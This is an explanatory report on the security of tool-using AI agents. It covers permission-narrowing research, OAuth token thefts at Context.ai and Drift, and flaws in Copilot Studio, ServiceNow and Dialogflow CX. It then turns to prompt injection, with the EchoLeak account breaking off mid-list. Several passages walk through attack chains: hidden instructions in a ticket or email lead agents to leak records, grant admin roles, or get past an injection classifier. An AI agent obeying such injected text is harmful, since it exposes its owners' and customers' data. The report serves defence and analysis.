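In MiniScope, Zhu and colleagues simulated three months of Gmail requests and found confirmation rates between 18% and 60%, depending on how cautious the simulated user was. Someone who gave an agent 20 requests a day would face about four confirmation questions at the lower rate and 12 at the higher. Four seems tolerable, but at 12 many people would probably stop reading them.

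Granting permissions step by step doesn't seem to leave an agent with much more access than planning ahead would. Xu generated 23,448 workflows from Google's tables, and in about 99% of them the stepwise approach ended with the minimum access for the whole workflow.

Some systems avoid extra questions by leaving unknown values unrestricted. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) restricts a parameter only if the request determines its value, and leaves it free if the agent has to look the value up. But an attacker may want to change exactly that value, such as the account that receives a payment.

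PAuth can sometimes restrict a value that nobody knows yet. One of its test users asks the agent to refund 10.00 that a friend has just sent, without giving the friend's account number. The slice allows a payment of that amount only to the sender of the matching transfer in the bank's own records. This answers the objection well when the request describes how to find the missing value. It doesn't help with Alice's list, because the user's request doesn't specify what is on it.

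Narrowing permissions also requires deciding what each task needs, and language models are uneven at this. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) cites a benchmark in which frontier models both withheld access that tasks required and granted access that tasks didn't need. Xu found that six frontier models did well when they could choose from a list of sufficient grants. In 99.0% of 1,708 decisions, they picked a grant that couldn't be reduced. But in 22.1% of decisions, another option on the list was at least as good on all four of Xu's measures of risk.

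The objection is convincing against a fixed list of permissions for a general assistant with vague instructions, but much less so for the support agent, which repeatedly reads a message, looks up an order and writes a reply. The burden on users is less certain, because these studies relied on benchmark tasks and simulated users. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* states that the field has no agreed criteria for judging such systems, and suggests measuring wrongful refusals, delay and the burden on users alongside the attacks prevented.

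### What companies can use now

Products already limit which functions an agent can call. Okta's *Fewer tools, fewer tokens* describes a feature that restricts an agent to the tools it may use for a particular user. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, advises customers to give each agent only the tools its tasks require, and to check calls independently instead of relying on the agent's judgement. These limits would stop the support agent from using a refund tool it didn't need, but wouldn't control who receives its emails.

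Some products also limit parameters. According to Sharma and colleagues, Amazon's AgentCore uses Cedar, a language for writing access rules, and can translate rules from ordinary language into Cedar. Such rules can, for example, forbid agents to email outside addresses without a manager's approval. OpenAI recommends placing these limits close to the effect they control, so that the payment system itself enforces a payment threshold.

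These rules apply to every task. As Sharma and colleagues point out, a $500 spending limit doesn't stop an agent from paying $499 when the user asked it to pay $100. Rich Authorization Requests, a 2023 extension to OAuth, lets an application request permission for specific values. But the values have to be known when the user consents, and each call needs its own permission, so a task with five calls could require five approvals.

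PAuth, Progent, MiniScope and the quarantine for acquired resources are still research designs. Progent is probably the easiest to adopt, since Shi and colleagues needed few code changes to add it to LangChain and OpenAI's Agents SDK, two popular toolkits for building agents.

The bicycle company could limit its agent considerably without any of them. The order system could return only the orders of the customer who wrote in and cap each refund at $20, and the mail server could restrict replies to the address that sent the message. Even with these limits, the agent might refund $20 to a customer who was owed $5.

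## What happens when a connected app is malicious or compromised?

An attacker who breaks into the platform behind Ruth's support agent may be able to copy the agent's tokens and call the mail service directly. Those calls bypass any limits enforced between the agent and its tools, such as Progent's. Limits enforced by the mail server and the order system can still apply, because those systems check each request themselves.

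Attackers have stolen tokens from at least two AI products since 2025. Tokens stolen from Context.ai, a small company that makes AI agents, led to a breach at Vercel, which hosts websites and applications for other companies. Tokens stolen from Drift, a sales chat agent, gave attackers access to its customers' Salesforce accounts. Both thefts would have worked even if the language models had behaved as intended.

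### The Vercel breach

In June 2025, Context.ai released its AI Office Suite, a consumer product that people could sign up for by themselves. Its agents built presentations, documents and spreadsheets, and could act in other applications if users let them. In its *Security Update* (2026), Context.ai said that Vercel was not a customer, but that at least one Vercel employee appeared to have signed up with a work account and granted "Allow All" permissions.

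In March 2026, Context.ai found an intruder in its Amazon cloud environment. It hired the security firm CrowdStrike to investigate, informed one customer, and closed both the cloud environment and the consumer product. It did not learn until 19 April, after hearing from Vercel and investigating further, that the intruder had probably also taken some users' OAuth tokens. Closing the servers had not stopped anyone with copies of those tokens from using them.

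Vercel (2026) disclosed the breach on the same day and later described what the attacker did next.

1. The attacker used the access gained through Context.ai to take over the employee's Google Workspace account.
2. That account gave the attacker access to the employee's Vercel account.
3. From there the attacker entered a Vercel environment and moved through the company's systems.
4. The attacker listed and decrypted customers' "non-sensitive" environment variables.

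An environment variable is a setting that a program reads when it runs, and developers often use one to hold a password or an API key. Vercel's customers can mark a variable as sensitive, which prevents anyone from reading its value later. A "non-sensitive" variable is one the customer didn't mark this way, so it could still contain a database password. Vercel told customers to replace any secrets stored in non-sensitive variables. It warned that deleting a project or an account wasn't enough, because a stolen key might still give access to the system it belonged to.

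Vercel first identified a limited subset of customers as affected and later found a small number of other accounts, but gave no total. It also found some compromised customer accounts that seemed unrelated to the breach. It confirmed with GitHub, Microsoft and others that nobody had tampered with the software packages it publishes for other developers. It closed the incident on 16 October.

Neither company has explained how a stolen token led to control of a Google account. A token doesn't normally let its holder sign in as the user. One guess is that the token could read mail, which may have exposed sign-in links or password-reset messages. Each company also has an interest in emphasising the other's role. Context.ai pointed out that Vercel's settings appeared to have allowed the broad grant. Vercel stressed that the compromise of Context.ai's app potentially affected hundreds of users across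 many organisations.

Trend Micro, a security company, traced the intrusion to an infection at Context.ai in about February 2026 by Lumma Stealer, a program that steals credentials. Neither Vercel nor Context.ai mentions the infection in its statement, and an earlier version of Trend Micro's analysis put the start of the intrusion around June 2024. In Help Net Security's *Vercel breached via compromised third-party AI tool*, a researcher said it was suspicious that a browser extension linked to Context.ai had disappeared from Google's store on 27 March. But Context.ai says it shut down the consumer product after finding the intruder that month, which could explain the removal.

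### The Salesloft Drift thefts

Drift is a chat agent that companies put on their websites to talk to potential buyers. It belongs to Salesloft, which sells software for sales teams. Many of these companies connect Drift to Salesforce, where they keep their sales records and support cases.

Salesloft hired Mandiant, Google's security consultancy, to investigate, and published the findings on its *Trust Center*. Mandiant found that an intruder had access to Salesloft's account on GitHub, a service for storing code, between March and June 2025 and downloaded material from it. The intruder then entered Drift's Amazon cloud environment and took the OAuth tokens for customers' connections.

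*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that the intruder used them to export large volumes of data from Salesforce from 8 August until at least 18 August. The data included support cases and records of users and sales opportunities. The intruder then searched it for passwords, Amazon cloud keys and tokens for Snowflake, a data-storage service. Larsen and colleagues, who work for Google, think the main aim was to collect credentials.

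Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. The number that lost data could be higher or lower.

To cut off the intruder, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active access and refresh tokens for Salesforce on 20 August. Salesforce had disabled the Drift connection by 27 August and every other Salesloft connection by 28 August, according to its *Security Advisories*. Salesforce said the incident did not stem from a vulnerability in its core platform.

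Salesloft at first said that customers who didn't connect Drift to Salesforce were unaffected. On 28 August, Google's investigators confirmed that the intruder had also stolen tokens for Drift Email and used them on 9 August to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Google then revoked those tokens, which had apparently stayed valid for about eight days after the Salesforce tokens stopped working.

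Salesloft also replaced the keys that Drift used to prove its identity, which invalidated all the affected OAuth tokens. It took Drift offline on 5 September and brought it back on 16 September. Customers who had connected other applications with API keys had to revoke those keys themselves, one application at a time. Martin reported in *Salesforce Re-Enables Salesloft Integrations (Except Drift) Following Hacks* that Salesforce later restored its connections to Salesloft's other products but not to Drift.

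### One vendor with many customers' tokens

A hosted agent platform has to store valid credentials for all its customers. If a platform held mailbox tokens for 500 companies, an attacker who copied them in a single break-in could read mailboxes at all 500, even if none of the companies had made a mistake. To get the same access by stealing passwords, the attacker would have to deceive at least one person at each company.

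The damage can also spread beyond the vendor's customers. Wiz's *Context.ai OAuth Token Compromise* calls the Vercel incident a double supply chain attack because the attacker went from Context.ai to Vercel and then to Vercel's customers. The Drift intruder similarly searched the stolen Salesforce data for keys to other systems.

Any hosted application that connects to other services can fail in this way, whether or not it uses AI. But agents may increase the risk, because a general office assistant is more useful when it can reach more applications, which gives people a reason to choose "Allow All".

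Multi-factor authentication doesn't stop a thief who has a working token, because it applies only at sign-in. The Drift intruder sent Salesforce a valid token and didn't have to sign in. Microsoft used to clear some warnings about risky sign-ins automatically if the session showed that the user had passed multi-factor authentication. According to *Microsoft Entra Documentation Changes* (2026), it no longer does this for warnings that suggest token theft, presumably because a stolen token can carry the same evidence.

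Multi-factor authentication is still worth having against stolen passwords. In an earlier notice about attacks on Snowflake customers, Salesloft said that the attackers had broken into accounts that required only a password. It considered its own accounts unlikely to be compromised because they used multi-factor authentication. That reasoning was sound for Snowflake passwords, but multi-factor authentication did not protect Drift's customers against the theft of tokens from Drift's own servers.

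### CoPhish: a genuine page and an attacker's app

An attacker can persuade an employee to grant access directly instead of breaking into a vendor. Datadog Security Labs' *CoPhish* (2025) demonstrates this with Microsoft's Copilot Studio. The attacker builds an agent in Copilot Studio and publishes it on the product's demonstration website, which has a genuine Microsoft address. The agent can belong to the attacker's own Microsoft account, so the attacker doesn't always need access to the target's company.

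1. The target follows a link to the agent's page, which resembles Microsoft's own Copilot services, and clicks "Login".
2. The button leads to Microsoft's consent screen for an application that the attacker has registered. The target accepts.
3. A genuine Microsoft service gives the target a code to type into the chat. This completes the sign-in, and the agent receives a token.
4. The agent sends the token to the attacker and carries on the conversation as normal.

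The token travels from Microsoft's servers to the attacker, so the target's web traffic shows no connection to the attacker's address. The attacker could also have the agent use the token immediately, for example to send mail as the target.

Copilot Studio made this possible by letting the builder choose where the login button leads and what the agent does with the token afterwards. An employee who checks the web address, as security training often recommends, would see that it belongs to Microsoft. Multi-factor authentication wouldn't help either, because the target would complete it for the attacker. Tying a token to a secret held by the application it was issued to is a recommended practice, but it wouldn't help here because the attacker controls that application.

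In CoPhish, the agent follows a fixed sequence of steps set by its builder, so the attack doesn't depend on a model misinterpreting its input. Datadog demonstrated the method on a test user and reported no victims, although SC Media's *Microsoft Copilot Studio agents exploited in new phishing campaign* makes it sound as if attackers were already using it. Microsoft told reporters that the method relied on social engineering (deceiving people) and that the company planned to address it, according to SC Media and TechRadar's *Experts warn Microsoft Copilot Studio agents are being hijacked*.

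Datadog found two groups still exposed under the consent rules of October 2025. Ordinary employees could approve access to their mail, chats, calendars and notebooks for an application registered inside their own company. An attacker would need an account there to register one, but by default any employee's account is enough. Application administrators, who manage a company's connected apps, could approve almost anything, including an application from outside the company, so an attacker targeting them didn't need an account inside it.

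### What Microsoft changed

Microsoft has tightened its default app consent policy three times since mid-2025. The counts below come from Topedia's *Microsoft-managed default app consent policy will block 8 additional permissions* (2026), which lists all 36 permissions that employees can no longer grant on their own under that policy.

| Rollout | Access that now needs an administrator's approval | Permissions added |
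|---|---|---|
| July to August 2025 | Files and SharePoint sites | 4 |
| October to November 2025 | Mail, calendars, Teams chats and online meetings | 24 |
| June to July 2026 | Contacts, tasks and lists of relevant people | 8 |

Microsoft (2025) said it changed the rules on files and sites because employees who approve outside apps can expose too much of a company's content. Some popular mail programs, such as Apple Mail and Thunderbird, are exempt from the rules on mail, so employees can still set up their phones without asking the IT department.

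The changes would have prevented much, but not all, of what Datadog demonstrated against ordinary employees. Datadog expected the autumn update to leave only the notebook permission open. However, Microsoft's published list of blocked permissions also omits permission to send mail, as does a later version for its China cloud. An employee could apparently still let an internal application send messages in their name. The application couldn't read the replies without another permission, but a convincing request from a colleague's address can still do harm.

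Administrators keep their wider powers, so the attack on them is still possible. The new defaults also don't apply to companies that have written their own consent rules, which may be stricter or looser than Microsoft's.

The largest gap is probably the access that employees approved before the rules changed. Microsoft's *Upcoming Secure by Default Settings Changes for Exchange and Teams APIs* (2025) states that people who have already approved an app can keep using it without interruption. Microsoft (2026) repeated this for the summer update. This policy avoids breaking tools that people rely on, but it also preserves any access that an employee granted carelessly or was tricked into granting.

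These rules wouldn't have affected the thefts from Context.ai or Drift as the companies described them, because the attackers used tokens for Google Workspace and Salesforce.

### Would the usual defences have worked?

Companies can restrict which apps employees connect, require an administrator's approval, make tokens expire sooner, and review old grants. The table gives a judgement on each measure, based on what the companies and Datadog have described.

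| Defence | Vercel | Salesloft Drift | CoPhish |
|---|---|---|---|
| App allowlist | Probably, unless Context.ai's app was on it | No | Yes for employees, if it covers internal apps; no for administrators |
| Administrator consent | Probably | No | Mostly for employees; no for administrators |
| Short-lived access tokens | Unlikely if the thief could renew them | No | No, but the attacker might have less time |
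| Review of old grants | Possibly | Only where a customer no longer needed Drift | No, but it could end the access |

An allowlist names the apps that employees may connect and blocks the rest. At Vercel, it would have stopped one employee from deciding for the whole company to trust Context.ai with a work account. It would have let Drift through, because Drift's customers had deliberately approved it and Salesforce offered it in its own app marketplace until the theft. An app's tokens can be stolen even when nothing about the app itself looks wrong.

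Requiring administrator consent leaves more room for judgement. An administrator might well have refused to give a consumer product access to everything, though a busy one might have approved the request. Microsoft recommends setting up a way for employees to request approval for an app. Without one, they may have no official way to get a useful tool and may use personal accounts instead. Administrator consent protects employees against CoPhish but makes administrators more attractive targets, because deceiving one can give an attacker far broader access. Datadog Security Labs advises companies to warn administrators that the consent rules won't stop them from approving a dangerous app.

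Short-lived access tokens give only limited protection. A thief who copied only a Gmail access token would usually lose access within an hour. But the Drift intruder also stole refresh tokens, according to The Hacker News, and remained active for at least ten days. A hosted application normally has to prove its identity when it uses a refresh token, which should stop a thief who has only the token, but a vendor's servers may store the application's credentials alongside its tokens. Larsen and colleagues recommend time limits on Salesforce sessions, which would at least reduce how long a thief could use a stolen session.

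Limiting how long the whole grant lasts would do more. If a person had to reapprove each connection every 30 days, a stolen refresh token would stop working within a month, though an unattended agent would also stop until somebody renewed its connection. PAuth would go further because the agent keeps no permissions after its task ends, which would leave a thief much less to steal. But even a token that lasts an hour may last too long in a CoPhish attack, because the agent can use it as soon as the target signs in.

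The Vercel employee's grant was at most about nine months old when Context.ai found the intruder, because the product had launched only the previous June. A quarterly review might have caught it. Context.ai's closure of the product was another good reason to remove the grant, but neither company has said when the attacker first used the token, so even prompt removal might have come too late. For CoPhish, Datadog suggests monitoring new consents to risky permissions, which could reveal an attack much sooner than a periodic review. Companies still have to find and review older grants, because Microsoft leaves them in place until somebody revokes them.

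Limiting the network addresses from which Drift's tokens could be used might have done more against the Drift thefts than any of these measures. Salesloft said that genuine Drift traffic comes only from a known set of addresses, and told customers to treat successful connections from anywhere else as suspect. The intruder used rented cloud servers and Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. A customer's Salesforce account would probably have rejected those requests if it had accepted Drift's tokens only from Drift's own addresses. An intruder able to send requests from Drift's servers could have avoided the restriction. A CoPhish agent that used its token inside Copilot Studio could also avoid an address restriction, because its requests would come from Microsoft.

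## How can an attacker act as someone else through an agent?

The intruders at Context.ai and Drift copied tokens and used them elsewhere. An attacker can also exploit tokens without copying them, by getting an agent to use them. One way is to make the platform identify the attacker as another user, so that the agent works with that user's permissions. The other is to use an agent that already holds someone else's credentials.

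A stranger might manage to sign in as Ruth and use her file agent. If the agent runs on Ruth's account, Owen could also use her access through it from his own account. Better proof of identity would stop the stranger but not Owen, because Owen is already signed in as himself.

### BodySnatcher: an email address as proof of identity

Many large companies use ServiceNow's software for IT support, HR requests and similar work. Aaron Costello, a researcher at the security software company AppOmni, found a flaw that let someone without an account act as any user of a company's ServiceNow system by supplying that user's email address. AppOmni reported the flaw, which it named BodySnatcher (CVE-2025-12420), to ServiceNow on 23 October 2025.

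The flaw involved Virtual Agent, ServiceNow's older chatbot. It works out what a user wants and then runs a fixed workflow, such as resetting a password or filing a ticket, so it isn't an agent of the kind Ruth built. Companies can connect it to Slack or Microsoft Teams so that employees don't have to open ServiceNow. ServiceNow then has to check that the connecting program is genuine, and the program can present a secret, in effect its password, for this check. ServiceNow also has to work out which employee is typing, and a feature called auto-linking does this by matching the person in Slack to a ServiceNow account.

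ServiceNow later added connections for outside AI agents, and Costello was able to chain four weaknesses together.

1. **A shared secret.** The new connections came with the same fixed secret for every customer. Anyone who learned it could use it to contact the chatbot of any company where the connections were active.
2. **Linking by email address.** A caller who had the secret could give a user's email address, and ServiceNow would link the caller to that user's account. It didn't ask for a password. Single sign-on and multi-factor authentication didn't help, because the attacker never went through the normal sign-in.
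3. **A path to agents.** ServiceNow had a separate entrance for outside agents, and that entrance required an account. It translated each request into Virtual Agent's format and passed it to an internal workflow that could start agents. An attacker could send a request in that format directly to Virtual Agent and avoid the account check. Customers generally believed that an agent could run only in channels where they had deployed it. Costello found that any active agent would run if the user had permission to run it.
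4. **A powerful example agent.** ServiceNow supplied an example agent that could create records in any table, including the tables that list users and their roles. It had the same internal identifier at every customer, so an attacker didn't have to find it first.

In his demonstration, Costello impersonated an administrator and had the example agent create a new user with the administrator role. He then reset the new user's password and signed in. Requiring single sign-on for everyone wouldn't have reliably prevented this, because an attacker could have told the agent to turn on another way of signing in.

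ServiceNow had set the agent's record-creating tool to ask for confirmation before acting. But the agent asked the person in the conversation, who was the attacker. The agent's replies went to an address Costello didn't control, so he couldn't see the request, but he could still send an approval, which the platform accepted as the administrator's.

Now Assist agents normally run with the permissions of the user who starts the conversation, the same arrangement that limited Owen to his own 600 files. BodySnatcher also shows that this protects other people's data only if the platform identifies the user correctly. An attacker who can impersonate any user can choose an administrator, and the agent will then run with that administrator's permissions.

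### The fix and the evidence of misuse

On 30 October 2025, a week after AppOmni's report, ServiceNow fixed the flaw on most of the systems it hosts by replacing the secret and removing the example agent. Customers who ran the software themselves had to install an update. The public catalogue entry didn't appear until 12 January 2026. The Stack reported that ServiceNow told Costello the delay gave those customers time to update, and that the company kept its advisory on a customer-only portal.

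ServiceNow gave the flaw a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-12420* (2026), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, also lists a score of 9.8 under an older version of the same scale.

ServiceNow said it had no evidence that anyone exploited the flaw before the fix, according to CyberScoop's *ServiceNow patches critical AI platform flaw that could allow user impersonation*. The official record, MITRE's *CVE-2025-12420* (2026), includes an assessment by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, that also lists no exploitation. But misuse may have been hard to spot. Costello told TechInformed that conversation logs don't show whether someone had impersonated the user. ServiceNow's statement therefore depends on how well it searched for other clues, such as an unfamiliar network address in the transaction logs or a new account with an outside email address.

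### Was it an AI flaw?

AppOmni called BodySnatcher "the most severe AI-driven security vulnerability uncovered to date". Snyk's *ServiceNow's Virtual Agent Vulnerability Shows Why AI Security Needs Traditional AppSec Foundations* (2026) argues that its causes were old. Developers had put a fixed password in the product, accepted an email address as proof of identity, and failed to check who could use a powerful function. Snyk thinks the agent amplified these mistakes. In the official record, ServiceNow doesn't mention agents and says only that an outsider could impersonate a user and do what that user was allowed to do. The record files the flaw under "Execution with Unnecessary Privileges", a category that isn't specific to AI.

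AppOmni also says that agents amplify traditional flaws, so the two companies disagree less than their headlines suggest. AppOmni's account of the chain lets readers separate what each weakness contributed.

| Weaknesses available to the attacker | What the attacker could do |
|---|---|
| The shared secret | Contact the chatbot as an unidentified outsider |
| The secret and linking by email | Send messages to support staff in an administrator's name, without seeing the replies |
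| Both of these and the path to agents | Run any active agent that the administrator could run |
| All four | Create a new administrator account |

AppOmni considered the risk from the first two weaknesses alone to be relatively small. A request falsely sent in an administrator's name might fool someone on the support desk, but that person would have to act on it, whereas the attacker could use the agent without fooling anyone.

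Snyk has the better account of the cause. A different secret for each customer would have made the attack much harder to repeat, and AppOmni says that requiring multi-factor authentication when linking accounts would have stopped it. Neither measure is specific to AI. A more cautious model probably wouldn't have helped much, because the request appeared to come from an administrator, and administrators create accounts all the time. But the consequences depended on the agent, so a company that judged the chatbot's sign-in flaw by what the old chatbot could do would have badly underestimated it.

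The claim that BodySnatcher was the most severe flaw of its kind is harder to support. AppOmni's report doesn't rank it against other AI flaws. AppOmni also had a commercial interest in the subject, having launched a product to protect ServiceNow's agents two months before it published the details (AppOmni, 2025). Snyk has an interest too, because it sells the kinds of testing its article recommends.

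Severity scores also measure what a flaw would allow, not the harm it caused. BodySnatcher has no known victims, whereas the Drift thefts exposed customers' data. ServiceNow has since had flaws with higher scores, including three with the maximum score that *Three CVSS 10.0 ServiceNow Flaws Could Let Unauthenticated Attackers Execute Code* (The Hacker News, 2026) reported in August 2026. Two months earlier, *ServiceNow reveals security issue affecting customer data* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported that someone had apparently abused another ServiceNow flaw to reach customer data. These later flaws may have had little to do with agents, but they make BodySnatcher look less exceptional as a security problem.

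### Connected Agents: borrowing the company's mailbox

An attacker can use an employee's mailbox without pretending to be that employee if an agent will use it for anyone who asks. In 2025, Microsoft announced Connected Agents, a Copilot Studio feature that lets one agent call another so that builders don't have to set up the same tool twice. For example, if an employee's support agent could already send mail from the support address, a colleague building an agent for returns could connect it to the support agent.

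Zenity, which sells security software for agents, found that Copilot Studio turned on a setting for every new agent that made its tools and knowledge available to other agents in the same environment. Zenity Labs' *Connected Agents* demonstrates how someone could abuse this setting.

Zenity isn't entirely clear about who could make the connection. It says in one passage that all other agents in the environment could call the agent, and in another that a person with editing rights to the agent could connect their own agent to it. In Zenity's scenario, the attacker already has access to the environment, perhaps as a guest or a departing employee.

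1. A builder creates a customer support agent and gives it a tool for sending email. The tool uses the builder's mailbox, because customers should receive replies from the support address and not from whichever employee runs the agent.
2. The attacker creates a second agent in the same environment and connects it to the support agent.
3. The attacker's agent calls the support agent and has it send a message of the attacker's choosing.
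4. The support agent sends the message with its stored credentials, so it leaves from the company's official address.

At the bicycle company, an angry employee could use this to tell customers to send their payments to a different bank account. Customers who checked the sender's address would find it correct. The employee wouldn't need Ruth's password or token, or need to change anything in her agent.

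An employee allowed to chat with the support agent might already be able to get it to send an email, but the connection lets that employee pass the ability on to other people. Zenity warns that if the attacker's agent were open to the public without sign-in, any visitor could send mail as the company. If Ruth had shared her agent with three colleagues, one of them could in effect share her mailbox with everybody.

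Ruth would also have trouble finding out. Each agent in Copilot Studio has an activity tab that is supposed to show its conversations and actions. When another agent called the support agent, the support agent's tab showed no messages. The call appeared in the calling agent's tab, but Ruth would have no reason to look there unless she already knew about that agent. Copilot Studio also didn't list the agents connected to hers. Zenity's own product shows both the connections and the calls.

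Some coverage claimed more than Zenity's evidence supports. Underhill (2025), in *Copilot Studio Feature Enables Silent AI Backdoors*, concluded from the empty activity tab that standard monitoring and audit mechanisms miss the abuse. Zenity's report covers what a builder can see within Copilot Studio, not what other Microsoft logs contain. The mail system would presumably also have a record of the messages, but it would attribute them to Ruth. Digital Watch's *Hackers abuse new AI agent connections* said that hackers were exploiting the feature, but Zenity described only its own demonstration.

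### Microsoft's response and the current default

Neither Zenity's report nor Underhill's article quotes a reply from Microsoft. In April 2026, Microsoft's documentation still described the connection setting as on by default. A builder can turn it off for each agent, according to Microsoft's *Connect to an existing Copilot Studio agent*.

The documentation also requires that both agents be in the same environment and that the builder of the called agent has published it. The person making the connection must own the called agent or have it shared with them. This last requirement should keep out a guest with whom nobody has shared the agent. It isn't clear whether Microsoft added it after Zenity's research or whether Zenity's description was too broad.

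The condition may not be very strict in practice, because Microsoft asks only that the agent be shared with the person and doesn't say that the person needs editing rights. If Ruth shared her agent with the whole company so that everyone could ask it questions, she might also be letting everyone connect their own agents to it. Microsoft's February 2026 list of common setup mistakes separately warns against sharing agents with an entire organisation or broad groups, and mentions limits on sharing as a remedy.

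According to Microsoft's documentation, the called agent may also have to be shared with the calling agent's users, depending on how a company handles sign-in. Where this is required, the attack might fail for anonymous visitors. Zenity tells companies to assume that anyone on the internet can reach an agent with the setting on. This overstates the risk for most agents, because someone inside the environment has to make the connection first, but it is a sensible assumption for an agent that can send mail from a stored account.

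Ruth could turn the setting off, because no other agent needs hers. Requiring each user to sign in to the mail tool would also stop the attack, but the replies would then come from the wrong mailbox. The mail server's limit on recipients would apply however many agents were connected, but an attacker could still send false replies to customers who had written in.

### Agents that recruit each other in ServiceNow

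In Copilot Studio, someone has to connect two agents. But AppOmni's research, which The Hacker News (2025) covered in November, showed that ServiceNow's agents could find each other on their own. If an agent couldn't finish a task alone, a program called the Orchestrator looked for another agent that could.

Three default settings made this possible. The language models customers could choose for these agents supported discovery. Agents deployed to the same chat interface automatically joined the same team, often without the customer realising. ServiceNow also marked each agent as discoverable when the customer published it.

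Costello tested this with two agents that only an administrator could use. One read and categorised IT support tickets. The other could read, create and update records. He also created an ordinary user who could file tickets but couldn't read anyone else's.

In one test of ServiceNow's agents, an ordinary user filed a ticket with instructions hidden in its description. When an administrator had an agent work on that ticket, the agent followed the instructions and called a second agent. The second agent copied the text of a confidential ticket into the user's ticket, where the user could read it. In other tests, the agents gave the attacker an administrator role or emailed records out of the company. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout.

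Both agents in this test ran with the administrator's permissions, so ServiceNow treated the copying as something the administrator was allowed to do, even though the attacker hadn't signed in as anyone else and couldn't use either agent. This is another case of the confused deputy problem, this time involving two agents. The first agent could read tickets but had no tool for changing them, so a security team reviewing only that agent might reasonably have considered it harmless.

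ServiceNow confirmed to AppOmni that the behaviour was intended, and updated its documentation. Costello also called it expected behaviour, not a bug. The AI Agent Index, a catalogue hosted by MIT, lists the finding as research into a risk, not an incident.

ServiceNow had some grounds for its position, since agents that can't call on each other are less useful and customers could change the settings involved. AppOmni also found that the attack worked only when the agents' tools could run without supervision. But a customer who doesn't know that two agents are on the same team is unlikely to look up how to separate them. Putting each new agent in its own team by default would have been safer, though customers would have had more to set up.

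Human approval would probably have worked better here than against BodySnatcher, where the attacker answered the confirmation request. Here, the second agent's request would have gone to the real administrator, who had asked for a ticket to be categorised and might have wondered why an agent was trying to copy a different one. AppOmni recommends supervision for any tool that can change records or send email, and separate teams for agents with different jobs, so that an agent that reads outsiders' text can't give tasks to a powerful one.

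### One edit permission in Google's Dialogflow CX

Companies use Google's Dialogflow CX to build chatbots and voice assistants for customers. *Rogue Agent* (2026), by the data security software company Varonis, describes how someone with permission to edit one of these agents could have taken control of others in the same project. A project is Google's term for a separately managed group of cloud resources.

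The permission allowed a developer to change an agent's playbook, the instructions that guide its conversations. A playbook could include Code Blocks, which contain the developer's own code, so anyone who could edit the playbook could also run code. Google ran the Code Blocks of every agent in a project in one shared environment, which the customer could not see or control. Varonis found that one agent's code could overwrite the program that ran the Code Blocks for all of them.

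An attacker could then read the other agents' conversations as they happened and choose what those agents told customers. For example, a bank's chatbot could ask a customer to sign in again, then send the password to the attacker. Unlike the CoPhish method that Datadog Security Labs demonstrated, this attack needed no fake agent, because customers would already be talking to the company's real one.

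The attacker could then restore the original playbook, so the agent's settings would look normal while the altered program kept running. Google's logs didn't record that anyone had overwritten it. Varonis also found that the shared environment could connect freely to the internet, even if the customer had set up Google's controls for keeping data inside a protected perimeter.

The flaw affected only agents that used Code Blocks, and an attacker needed editing rights to exploit it (The Hacker News, *Rogue Agent Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Hijack Google Dialogflow CX Chatbots*, 2026). It would have mattered little to a company where the same few developers maintained every agent, but much more to one that let a contractor edit a simple opening-hours chatbot in the same project as its payments chatbot.

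Varonis reported the flaw in November 2025. Google released a first fix in April 2026 and completed the fix in June, about seven months after the report. ServiceNow had fixed BodySnatcher in a week, but replacing a secret and removing an agent is probably much easier than separating code that shares an environment.

Varonis knew of no attacks before the fix. Google said it had no known indication of customer compromise and that customers didn't need to do anything, according to Axios' *Google patched AI chatbot flaw that could have exposed customer conversations* (2026). But Varonis says that it and Google recommend checking past playbook changes for anything suspicious. This seems worthwhile because a playbook edit may be the only trace of an attack that the customer can find.

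Other flaws in Dialogflow CX have given people with permission to edit an agent power over much more than that agent. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-12952* (2025) describes one that let developers who could edit an agent's connections to outside programs access resources across the project. Google fixed it in February 2025. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-4764* (2026) describes another, with a severity score of 9.4, that could let users with certain roles take over a project by importing a malicious playbook. Google fixed it in March 2026.

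Tenable, another security company, found a case closer to Ruth's file agent. Some Dialogflow tools ran under an account that Google had given broad permissions. A person who could edit an agent's tools could use that account to start other programs in Google's cloud, even if they lacked permission to run them directly.

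## How can an email or a file turn an agent against its owner?

In AppOmni's ServiceNow test, an ordinary user misused an administrator's agents by hiding instructions in a ticket. A stranger can try the same thing by email. Suppose someone emails the bicycle company about a missing parcel and adds a passage that looks like an update to the agent's instructions. The passage tells the agent to include the names and addresses from the last hundred orders in its reply.

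1. The mail server accepts the message, as it would accept any customer's.
2. The harness gives the model the message along with Ruth's instructions, and the model takes the added passage for an instruction.
3. The model requests the orders. The agent's token permits it to read any order, so the order system returns them.
4. The agent sends its reply. Its token also permits sending mail, so the addresses leave the company.

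Every access check passes because it tests only the token and the requested action, not who wrote the instructions that led to the request. The logs show the support agent reading orders and answering a customer, which is its routine work.

An email or a file can turn an agent against its owner by including instructions that the agent follows, an attack called prompt injection. It is hard to prevent because the model receives instructions and outside material as one body of text. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) contrasts it with SQL injection, an older attack that enters database commands into a form and that developers can block by checking each field's contents.

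Such theft is possible when an agent has access to private data, exposure to malicious text and a way to send data out. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, calls this combination the "lethal trifecta". Removing any one of the three would stop the theft, but Ruth's support agent needs some of each to do its job.

The text can also arrive in a file. If a supplier's price list contained hidden instructions and Ruth saved it in the file store, her file agent might read them weeks later while answering a question from Owen. That agent has no tool for sending mail, but its answer can still carry data out of the company.

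### EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using the mail and files they can open. In January 2025, Aim Labs, the research team at Aim Security, privately reported to Microsoft that an outsider could steal some of that material by sending one email. The attack, named EchoLeak, got past several safeguards in turn. Reddy and Gujral reconstruct it from Aim Labs' account.

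1. Microsoft used a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, to catch injected instructions. The email read like an ordinary business request to its human recipient, and the classifier let it through.
2. The employee later asked Copilot a question. Copilot's search retrieved the outsider's email and placed it beside internal documents.
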